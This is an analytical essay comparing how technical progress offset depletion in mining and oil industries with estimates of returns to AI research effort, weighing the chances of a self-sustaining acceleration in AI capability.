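Each rate in this table is the yearly change in cost, or in inputs per unit of output, that depletion or technical progress would have caused on its own. A dash means there is no comparable separate rate.

| Case and measure | Period | Depletion | Technical progress | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World copper, energy | 1930s–2010s | +0.6% | −0.6% | Level |
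| American copper, all inputs | 1972–92 | – | – | Down 1% a year |
| North-east English coal, all inputs | 1740s–1860s | – | At least −0.1% | Down 0.1% a year |
| British coal, labour | 1865–1913 | – | – | Up 0.5% a year |
| American onshore wells, cost | 1939–68 | +4.2% | −2.4% | Up 1.7% a year |
| American gas, finding cost | 1970–89 | +22% | −16% | Up 2.7% a year as simulated (2.3% in fact) |
| Large American oil companies, finding cost | 1977–94 | +7% to +12% on average | −15% to −18% by 1994 | Up until 1989, then down |
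| Eight world oil regions, finding cost | 1981–2009 | – | – | Mostly down until the mid-1990s, later up |
| Gulf of Mexico, physical inputs | 1947–98 | – | – | Down 0.2% a year |
| American shale oil, cost | 2000s–2026 | – | – | Down, then up in the early 2020s |
| Witwatersrand gold, cost | 1890s | – | – | Down sharply |
| South African gold, labour | 1988–2024 | – | – | Up 0.4% a year |
| Australian mining, labour and capital | 1974–2007 | +2.5% | −2.3% | Level |

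The estimated effect of depletion ranges from 0.6% to 22% a year, yet most of the net results are within 1% of zero. Progress probably does offset depletion to some extent, because companies move to poorer deposits when better techniques let them. But part of the apparent balance comes from methods like Norgaard's, in which any overestimate of depletion also inflates the estimate of progress. The net results avoid this problem, so they are safer to use in a forecast.

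The three questions have these answers:

| Industry | Outside sources of research and other inputs | Did unit cost fall? | Did that need growing outside inputs? | Did the gains supply the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Power generation, chemicals, machine makers | Until about 2000 | Largely | Weakly |
| British coal | Cornish engine builders, farm workers | In London, not at the pithead | Yes | Fuel only |
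| Oil and gas before shale | Computing, marine engineering, higher prices | At times | Yes | Partly, as know-how |
| American shale | Government programmes, higher prices | At first | Yes | Partly, as know-how and cash |
| South African gold | Glasgow chemists, foreign capital, migrant labour | In the 1890s, not recently | Yes | Partly, from old waste |
| Australian mining | American machinery, computing | No | Yes | Hardly |

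### Leads, bursts and loops

Technology got ahead of depletion for a time in every industry, but it rarely stayed ahead for long. In the oil studies, its leads lasted five to about sixteen years. The energy needed to produce copper fell for about forty years and then rose again. Australian mining productivity fell by 24% between 2000 and 2006, which returned it to its 1974 level, so it must have risen by about a third between 1974 and 2000. The longest lead, in the coal mines of north-east England, lasted more than a century but raised productivity by only about 13%.

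Several gains came in bursts after a new method, such as cyanide, flotation, three-dimensional seismic surveys and the fracturing of horizontal wells. Cyanide is the only case in which one method clearly accounted for most of the gain. In the Gulf of Mexico, learning by doing contributed about twice as much as identifiable inventions. Bursts can also happen without an invention. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009) cites a study of iron mines around the Great Lakes, where labour productivity doubled in the early 1980s, mainly because companies reorganised work to compete with Brazil.

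All six industries drew on growing inputs from outside, so there is no case without such inputs to compare them with. For example, nobody knows how quickly copper mining would have improved without cheaper electricity or the chemistry developed in other industries.

None of the six industries had gains that produced ever faster gains. British coal had the most direct feedback loop, but that loop supplied only fuel. The oil companies Fagan studied came closest to acceleration, since technical change lowered their finding costs at an increasing rate until 1994. But much of that technology depended on computers, and by the end of the decade depletion was again outpacing technical change in most oil regions. Each of these near misses is a single case, and the six industries aren't fully independent because they shared the same cheap fuel, computers and commodity booms.

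### American extraction costs from 1870 to 1957

For a wider sample, the usual starting point is *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), by the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse. Barnett (1961), in *The Measurement of Change in Natural Resource Economic Scarcity*, had complained that people treated growing scarcity as a fact that needed no proof. He and Morse tested it by calculating how much labour and capital American farms, mines, forests and fisheries used per unit of output. Krautkraemer (2005), in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, gives their results, with 1929 set at 100:

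| Sector and inputs | 1870–1900 | 1919 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals, labour and capital | 211 | 164 | 47 |
| Agriculture, labour and capital | 132 | 114 | 66 |
| Rest of the economy, labour and capital | 136 | 118 | 68 |
| Sawlogs, labour only | 59 | 108 | 90 |

The unit cost of minerals fell by more than three-quarters while the country's use of them rose 40-fold. The fall also sped up, from about 0.9% a year between 1900 and 1919 to 3.2% a year between 1919 and 1957. Of the long extraction records described here, this one is the most favourable to technology.

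Forestry was the exception. The labour needed per unit of sawlogs rose by more than 80% up to 1919, then fell slightly. *Productive and exchange scarcity* reports that the relative price of American forest products rose for 150 years and levelled off after the Second World War. This fits a theory in which prices stop rising once plantations, which have no equivalent in mining, replace old forest.

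Barnett and Morse did not count energy, so a mine that replaced workers with diesel engines would have looked more efficient than it was. This objection is weaker for minerals than for agriculture. Krautkraemer cites evidence that output per unit of energy also rose in American mining from 1919 to the mid-1950s, when unit cost fell fastest. It later dropped to half its peak. In agriculture, output per unit of energy fell from 1910 to 1973.

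Hall and Hall (1984), in *Concepts and Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*, note that unit costs also leave out public inputs such as education, transport networks and research. Barnett and Morse's figures therefore show whether costs fell, but not whether the fall depended on increases in those inputs.

Later data are less uniform. *Increasing resource scarcity* compared costs after 1957 with Barnett and Morse's period and found that scarcity was still mostly decreasing. But Hall and Hall found that the unit costs of American coal, oil and gas, and electricity reached their lowest point between 1968 and 1973 and then rose. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 cannot have started the rise for coal and electricity, which began earlier. New environmental laws probably explain some of the rise, because they made companies pay for damage that others had previously borne. This added a real cost, but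 it does not mean that coal had become harder to mine.

Livernois also describes a study of Canadian asbestos mining that separated the effects of technology and depletion. Total factor productivity would have risen by 76% between 1953 and 1982 if ore quality had not declined, about as much as in the textile industry. It actually rose by 13%, because depletion offset most, but not all, of the gain from technology.

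### Slade's U-shaped prices

Prices cover more materials and more years than cost studies do. Slade (1982), in *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*, argued that they should follow a U-shaped path. In her model,

price = h + k + λ

where h is the part of the extraction cost that rises as miners turn to poorer ore, and k is the part that falls as technique improves. The last term, λ, is the value of a unit left in the ground for later sale. If technique improves quickly at first and then more slowly, k flattens out while h keeps rising, so the price falls and later turns upwards.

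Slade fitted straight lines and U-shaped curves to the real prices of eleven metals and fuels from 1870 to 1978. Some lines sloped up and others down. All the curves bent upwards, as she had predicted, and the bend was statistically significant for everything except lead. Every price had passed its lowest point.

Most mineral prices then fell for about two decades. Slade's data had ended in a decade of oil shocks, which would pull the end of almost any fitted curve upwards. She also judged copper too early, concluding that depletion had outpaced technology since about 1940 because the industry had found no fundamentally new technique. But solvent extraction was already in use on a small scale, and an observer in the early 1920s could have made the same mistake about flotation.

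Economists have since disagreed about whether the U-shape is real. Livernois describes a test by Berck and Roberts, who added thirteen years of data and found no sign that the prices of most of the commodities return to their trend after a shock, so a curve fitted to past prices is no guide to future ones. Lee, List and Strazicich allowed for sudden breaks in the trend and found stable trends between the breaks, more of them falling than rising, but no pattern common to all eleven commodities. Moazzami and Anderson, who allowed prices to adjust slowly to inflation, still found a U-shape for most of the commodities.

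Livernois shows why the data may be slow to settle the matter. He simulated 100 periods of prices in a model where scarcity eventually pushes prices up, adding slowing technical progress, four surprise discoveries and random noise. The first fifty or sixty periods showed little sign of the eventual rise.

*From Boom to Bust* (Jacks 2017), the longest recent price study, followed 40 commodities from as early as 1850 to 2015. Energy and precious metals became more expensive over the long run, grains and crops such as cotton became cheaper, and other metals and minerals were mixed. Jacks's 2024 update puts the overall real price increase at 41% between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28% a year. That average depends heavily on oil, because the commodities are weighted by their value in 1975, when oil made up about a quarter of the total.

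The starting year matters as much as the weights. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the real price of five metals would fall over ten years, and he won. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, extends the comparison to 2024 for four of the five:

| Metal | Real price in 2024 compared with 1980 | Compared with 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Higher | Lower |
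| Chromium | Higher | Higher |
| Nickel | Lower | Lower |
| Tin | Lower | Higher |

### Why price is a poor measure of the contest

A real price compares an industry with the rest of the economy. Suppose a mine needs 1% less labour and machinery per tonne each year, so technology is outpacing depletion. If other industries need 2% less each year, the mine's product still becomes about 1% a year more expensive relative to theirs. A real price can therefore rise even when a mine is becoming more productive. If it stays level, mining has improved about as fast as the rest of the economy, which is harder than keeping its own costs level.

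Sellers and governments also affect prices. The US Treasury fixed the dollar price of gold from 1934 to 1972, and Jacks notes that a Texas state agency largely set world oil prices until 1973. Livernois reviews several studies of Canadian nickel, where one company dominated the world market. They found that most of the gap between price and extraction cost came from that company's market power, and very little from the value of the nickel left in the ground.

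Demand also moves prices. Jacks finds cycles in which prices stay above their long-run trend for years or even decades, usually when large countries are industrialising. A forecaster could easily mistake the rise in such a cycle for depletion, or the fall for technological progress. The index used to adjust for inflation can also distort the price trend, as it did for copper, and Jacks concedes that his own index may understate the rise in real prices.

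For these reasons, costs and physical inputs are better evidence than prices of whether technology is outrunning depletion. *The Uncertain Future* goes further and says that projections of past prices or costs turn out right mostly by luck. It recommends studying the causes separately: how much of the resource lies in poorer deposits, how fast demand uses up the better ones, and how quickly techniques improve.

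### Closed mines and moving production

Cost records are biased too, because mines that depletion makes unprofitable close and drop out of the average. For example, three mines of equal size might have costs of $50, $70 and $90 a tonne, an average of $70. Depletion then raises each mine's cost by 20%, to $60, $84 and $108. If the price is $100, the third mine closes, and the average for the other two is $72. The industry's average cost has risen by only 3%, even though each mine's cost rose by 20%.

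The same thing happens on a larger scale when production moves between countries. South African gold output fell by about 90%, but buyers could get gold from Australia and elsewhere. American copper mines lost much of their market to foreign mines in the 1970s and early 1980s. In a world average, these moves look like stability. The average is the right measure for someone who needs copper, but it overstates how often miners overcame depletion at their own sites.

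Moving to new regions also works only while better ones remain. Barnett and van Muiswinkel (1980), in *Minerals Scarcity and Economic Change*, note that the classical theory of depletion assumes people already know where the best deposits are. In practice, miners have often worked poor deposits while better ones were undiscovered or closed by law. Opening a new region can therefore lower costs without better technique, but Humphreys found no recent opening on the scale of Chile, Peru and Indonesia.

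Commodities can also disappear from the record. Jacks includes only those with at least $5 billion of production in 2011. He expects this rule to make little difference to his results, and he is probably right about the value of production today. But the rule excludes materials that were once important and then lost their markets, and a forecaster would need those cases to know how contests between technology and depletion end.

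### Chilean nitrate

One case is sodium nitrate from Chile's Atacama Desert, which in 1900 was the world's main source of nitrogen for fertiliser and explosives. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the deposits would run out within decades and that wheat harvests would then fall short. He urged chemists to find a way to use nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber did so in 1909 by combining nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia, and the German company BASF opened the first commercial plant in 1913.

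Chilean nitrate mining improved too. In the 1920s the Guggenheim family's company introduced mechanical digging and a new leaching process that could treat much poorer ore. But synthetic nitrogen had taken most of the market by the 1930s, and Chile's exports never regained their old importance, although plenty of nitrate was still in the ground.

So farmers got their nitrogen even though mining technique fell behind. Someone who studied only nitrate mines would see a failure and miss one of the century's great successes, in fertiliser. The research behind the new process came from outside the mining industry. The process also used natural resources, since its hydrogen came from coal at first and later mostly from natural gas.

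Nitrate is one of many cases in which people met a need by switching materials. Krautkraemer notes that American farmers in the 1920s used about a quarter of their cropland to feed draft animals, land that tractors later freed for growing food. During the energy crises of the 1970s, according to Econlib, homeowners replaced heating oil with insulation, and some ranchers reportedly went back to cattle drives to save petrol. It is hard to estimate how often substitution relieves a shortage, because the substitute may be counted in a different industry's statistics.

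### Base rates for a forecaster

Nine of the records cover about thirty years or more and give an overall result. Costs or inputs per unit stayed close to level in five of them: the energy used for copper, coal in north-east England, the Gulf of Mexico, Australian mining and Canadian asbestos. They rose in three: American onshore wells, British coal after 1865 and South African gold. The last two look nearly level in the table, but they are counted as rises because they measure only labour, which should have fallen as the mines bought more machinery. The one clear, sustained fall was in American minerals between 1870 and 1957. The records overlap and use different measures, and closed mines make some of them look too good, so these counts are only a rough guide to the odds.

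Copper, oil, shale and gold each had at least one spell of several years in which technology clearly outpaced depletion, and most of those spells ended. A decade of falling costs is therefore normal in an extractive industry, and is poor evidence about costs over the following thirty years.

None of the six industries had self-driven acceleration, but six is a small sample. Even if the cases are treated as independent and two in five industries were capable of it, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding none in a sample of six. All six industries also had to hire people to do their research, so a forecaster can apply this result with some confidence only to industries that do the same.

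## AI research measured by the same test

AI companies also hire people to do their research, but they are building a product that could take over that work. In that case, progress with a fixed stock of chips would speed up only if r were above 1. Forecasters can estimate r from figures for efficiency and research effort, though these are not very good.

### Estimating r

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought roughly estimates r for algorithms of all kinds. On large datasets, the typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computing graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, although Forethought puts little weight on this estimate.

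Researchers usually measure AI efficiency by how much less computing power a system needs to reach a fixed score. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the main estimates and adds his own. Two of those he collects come from Forethought papers. One is the paper by Eth and Davidson that supplied the toy example of AI researchers writing papers, and the other is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden.

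| Estimate | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and co-authors | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (Forethought) | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson (Forethought) | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |

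The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others rest largely on judgement. Eth and Davidson's range also describes a period when companies were buying more chips every year. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply of chips. Both Forethought papers draw on the same study of computer vision by the research group Epoch AI, so their estimates are not fully independent.

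Davidson and Houlden start from that study's figure of 1.4 and adjust it five times:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in computer vision per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Add: cheaper training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Add: improvements made after training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Subtract: no growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Subtract: no larger machines on which to discover new algorithms | 1.7 |
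| Subtract: easier improvements used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting figure only because large adjustments nearly cancel out. For the first adjustment, Forethought chose to multiply by 2, because small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Using 1.7 would lower the final r to about 1.0, and using 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5.

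The last adjustment is for depletion. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips could run. They guess that this limit lies 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. If it lies 11 factors of ten away and r starts at 1.2, r drops below 1 after software has improved about 70-fold, and progress then slows. They still see about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, partly because full automation would speed up software research, by a factor of about eight in their central estimate.

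### More AI researchers or better ones

The growth formula behind these estimates treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power delivers on tasks AI can already do, from progress in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

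Greater efficiency is not enough on its own, because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. If AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited computing power would increase research output only about sixfold, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well work on one task can substitute for work on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370-fold.

Greater capability is not enough either. If a company has 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, its total research labour is equivalent to 2,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI learns to do. Learning more tasks spreads the same computing power over more tasks. With the same chips, the AI workforce grows only if each AI researcher needs less computing power.

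Tadepalli's model therefore has a separate r for each kind of progress, and a software intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = k × s × growth of time horizon / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that an AI completes half the time. A longer horizon adds more to capability if much of the remaining work lies just beyond the present one, and k captures this. At Tadepalli's value of k, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The factor s is the share of the horizon's growth that came from software and not from more computing power. The last parameter, σ, measures how easily work on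 one task can substitute for work on another. His main values are:

| Input | Central value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 a year | Four studies of AI efficiency |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 a year | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 a year | A doubling every 131 days since 2023 |
| s | 0.46 | A study separating software from computing power |
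| k | 1.31 | How long people took on METR's test tasks |
| σ | 0.61 | An economic model of automation |

These are continuous growth rates, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year and 0.86 means growing about 2.4-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Capability returns are 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Capability therefore seems to be improving fast enough, while efficiency is almost exactly on the borderline.

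To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on noisy data about past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

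The simulation may understate a weakness in the capability estimate. Tadepalli fitted k to the 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Much AI research consists of projects lasting weeks or months. If long projects are a larger share of research than those 15 tasks suggest, each doubling of the horizon opens up less new work. But even at the bottom of his range for k, with the other inputs unchanged, capability returns would be about 1.4.

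### Better ideas or bigger machines?

The four studies behind Tadepalli's efficiency figure disagree widely:

| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run AI at a fixed science score | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

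He gives the first a weight of one half, because it measures the cost of running AI, and gives each of the others one sixth. But the first is indirect, because it infers efficiency from the prices of a few openly available models over a short period. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but price alone is a very misleading measure of efficiency because it also reflects cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run.

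The fourth figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed 2,700-fold, leaving about 2.6-fold that would have helped small machines just as much. If most progress comes from finding out what works on ever larger machines, much of it could stop once the number of chips stops growing. The gain would be partly due to the machines, much as half of the rise in output per well in one shale region came from where companies drilled.

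An r of 0.10 is probably too low for a company that already has enormous machines, since its researchers may not yet have found everything that works at that scale. Forethought made a much smaller correction for the same problem, lowering r by a little under half after comparing two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. The gap between these corrections affects the forecast more than most other disagreements about r.

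Some of the measured progress may also reflect better training data. This counts as a return from AI companies' own gains if they can generate the data themselves, but as an outside input if they have to buy more of it from human experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Companies have responded by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which works well in mathematics and programming but is harder to apply in fields such as biology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that most past algorithmic progress allowed models to learn more from existing data. If so, a shortage of data would be less of an obstacle.

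### Do experiments need more chips?

Researchers test most of their ideas about AI by training models, which takes computing power. In Tadepalli's model, computing power only runs the AIs doing the research, and he names the omission of experiments as an important limitation. Oil companies have a similar problem, because better analysis can reduce the number of dry holes but they still have to drill.

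Tadepalli reports an estimate by Ho and Whitfill that about two-thirds of AI research spending goes on computing power. If research effort depends on computing power and labour in the same proportions, doubling the AI workforce with chips fixed raises research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). In that case, r would have to exceed 3 before progress accelerated, and no central estimate in the first table is that high.

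However, spending shares may be a poor guide to what would happen if labour became abundant. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Under the same kind of formula, this implies a weight of about 0.22 for computing power instead of 0.67, so r would have to exceed only about 1.3. But the researchers were guessing about the effect of losing computing power, and an explosion would involve adding far more labour than they had ever experienced.

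Whitfill and Wu, whose results Tadepalli also reports, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If it is above 1, labour can replace computing power fairly easily, and if it is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions. They got 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research, but −0.10, effectively 0, when they counted experiments on the scale of the largest models. An explosion remains possible under the first estimate, but a fixed stock of chips would stop it under the second.

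The choice between them depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also lets an experiment of a given size run on less computing power, and a large AI workforce could design experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early. But the most advanced models keep getting larger, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether the computing power needed for useful experiments has to grow with the largest models.

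### Picking the low apples

A single r also assumes that difficulty increases smoothly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 60. Once it has picked those 60, a second robot of the same height adds nothing. People have to pick the rest until somebody builds a taller robot. Each new generation of AI would therefore produce a burst of progress that quickly runs out, much as cyanide and flotation produced bursts in mining.

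The evidence includes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21% and has since spread to much larger models. Two improvements from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also let an agent work on his own training code for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had not found those changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

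Progress sustains itself in this model only if each generation reaches enough new apples to make the next generation taller by at least as much as it grew itself. That depends on how many apples hang just above its current reach, much as a copper mine's future depends on how much copper is in the ore just below its cut-off grade.

The evidence in the model dates from early 2026, and AI has since become much more capable. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems left by Paul Erdős and that some six hundred remained. Later in 2026, AI systems settled open problems that were far more famous. In the model's terms, the robot has grown a great deal. These results do not measure r, because a proof does not make AI cheaper to run, and nobody has compared the number of such proofs with the research effort behind them.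 Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check, so success in mathematics may be weaker evidence about research that needs slow experiments.

### How short can a cycle get?

Even with r above 1, each pass through the feedback loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time. It might be seconds for an agent rewriting its own instructions, months for training a new model, and decades for replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips.

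Suppose the first cycle takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many cycles would then fit into six months, and capability could in principle grow without limit by the end. Now suppose instead that the second cycle takes half of three months, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on. The cycles still shrink towards zero, but the first 30 take about a year and the total time grows without limit. Capability can therefore become infinite by a fixed date only if the cycles shrink fast enough for their total time to stay finite.

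Ord thinks it much more likely that the generation time will reach some minimum. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can now take three months or more. Forethought suggests that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten them. For example, a company with a 30-fold gain could train three times as fast and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. That would delay the problem, but training, testing or experiments would probably still take some minimum time.

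A minimum cycle length would still allow very fast progress. If every cycle took three months and four successive cycles multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the gain over the year would be 1,024-fold. Ord expects even this kind of acceleration to end. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once cycles cannot get any shorter, and finally slow as the software approaches its limits.

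### How much AI speeds up research now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality. In March 2026, 130 members of its research teams estimated how much more they produced with its latest model than they would without AI. The median estimate was four times as much, which Anthropic also considers somewhat too high.

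Fixed tests show how quickly the models have improved. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the average result was three times faster than the original code, and by April 2026 it was about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code four times faster. But this task is well defined and has a clear score, and people at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

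In one project, AI agents also designed the experiments. Anthropic had them work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and perfect supervision. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

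It is unclear how much faster AI progresses when researchers get more done. Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace would take about a 40-fold gain in productivity, roughly ten times the gain observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and thinks that making research labour about five times faster would be enough. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 on Anthropic's figure and 1.8 on Redwood's.

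According to Globaia, METR found a similar effect in an outside study of Anthropic from August to October 2026, which used internal data, interviews and the scores of unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training computing power as a cause. AI was mostly helping human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

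A rise in the pace of progress is weak evidence of a feedback loop unless researchers can identify its cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That coincided with a new kind of model trained to reason step by step, at a time when AI did little of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same index to estimate whether the present loop could sustain itself. They calculate that, for it to do so, a one-point rise in AI capability would have to increase research productivity by at least 15%. Since companies introduced coding agents, the increase has been about 9%, based on engineers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up. The loop has been getting stronger, but by this measure it is still too weak to sustain an acceleration unless outside inputs keep growing. The value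 of r could still be above 1, because r describes what would happen once AI did all the research, and people still do an important part of it.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation behind the 9% very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want AI companies to publish more of the relevant data. The paper's list of such data includes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

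### The three questions

**The cost per unit has fallen very quickly.** The computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to figures that Tadepalli cites. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. None of the resource industries improved nearly as fast. But the cost of discovering each further improvement has risen.

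These gains depended on growing outside inputs. Staff at leading AI companies more than doubled each year after late 2022, and the computing power used to train the most advanced models grew about 4.5-fold a year. Investors and customers paid for both. Chips and electricity came from other industries, as did the computers used in oil exploration.

AI now supplies some of the labour for further AI research, and its share is growing. It writes most of Anthropic's code and has probably helped to double the company's pace of progress on some tasks. British coal, by contrast, supplied the mines only with fuel. If Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% is roughly right, AI still supplies less than the next round of research requires.

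### What the base rates add

A forecaster can combine the mining record with a direct estimate of r by weighting each by its precision. Suppose she starts with no strong view, so her middle estimate for r is 1 and she is 95% sure it lies between 0.1 and 10. She then learns that none of the six resource industries had self-driven acceleration, and halves all three numbers, giving a middle estimate of 0.5 and a range of 0.05 to 5. Halving them is only an illustration, since the mining records contain no value of r to average with hers.

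Next she takes account of Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07, with their interval of 0.45 to 2.52. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the direct estimate gets 88% of the weight, because its range is much narrower than hers. Her probability that r is above 1 then changes as follows:

| Evidence about AI | Ignoring the mining record | Using the mining record |
|---|---|---|
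| None | 50% | 28% |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 56% | 48% |
| The same estimate with limits of 0.19 and 6 | 52% | 39% |

The mining record lowers the probability by 22 percentage points without direct evidence, but by only 8 with Tadepalli's estimate. The last row doubles the width of his interval on the logarithmic scale to allow for problems such as scale and the computing power needed for experiments. The mining record then makes a difference of about 14 points. Adding the other published estimates as if they were independent would make the base rates look even less important, but several share the same data and would have the same errors.

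## Where the comparison breaks down

The mining record should lower a forecaster's estimate of r only to the extent that AI research resembles mining. The two differ in at least seven ways, some of which matter much more than others.

### Ideas can be reused

A tonne of copper ore can go through only one mill. People can also discover an idea only once, but everyone who knows it can then apply it without using it up. For example, the training method Muon spread from the speed contest for a small language model to Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers). Cunningham and Shetty also cite AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which freed 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

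Mining techniques spread in the same way, as the cyanide process did from Glasgow to Johannesburg. But miners have to apply them to worse and worse rock, while a software improvement usually keeps its value until something better replaces it. This durability helps AI's gains accumulate, but it is no reason to raise an estimate of r, because r already reflects the past improvements that are still in use.

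Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that reuse also has a drawback. A second copper mine produces copper worth as much as the first mine's, but a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing. Suppose 20 improvements are within reach and two laboratories each find a random ten. On average, five of their finds are the same, so together they find 15. Copies of a single AI model might overlap more, because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

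### AI can supply its own research labour

This is the most important difference. The coal loop could stretch a 10% saving to only 10.7%, because fuel was about 7% of a mine's costs. The same calculation gives much larger savings for an industry that supplies more of its own inputs:

| Share of costs that the industry supplies to itself | Total saving from a 10% improvement |
|---|---|
| 7% | 10.7% |
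| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | No limit |

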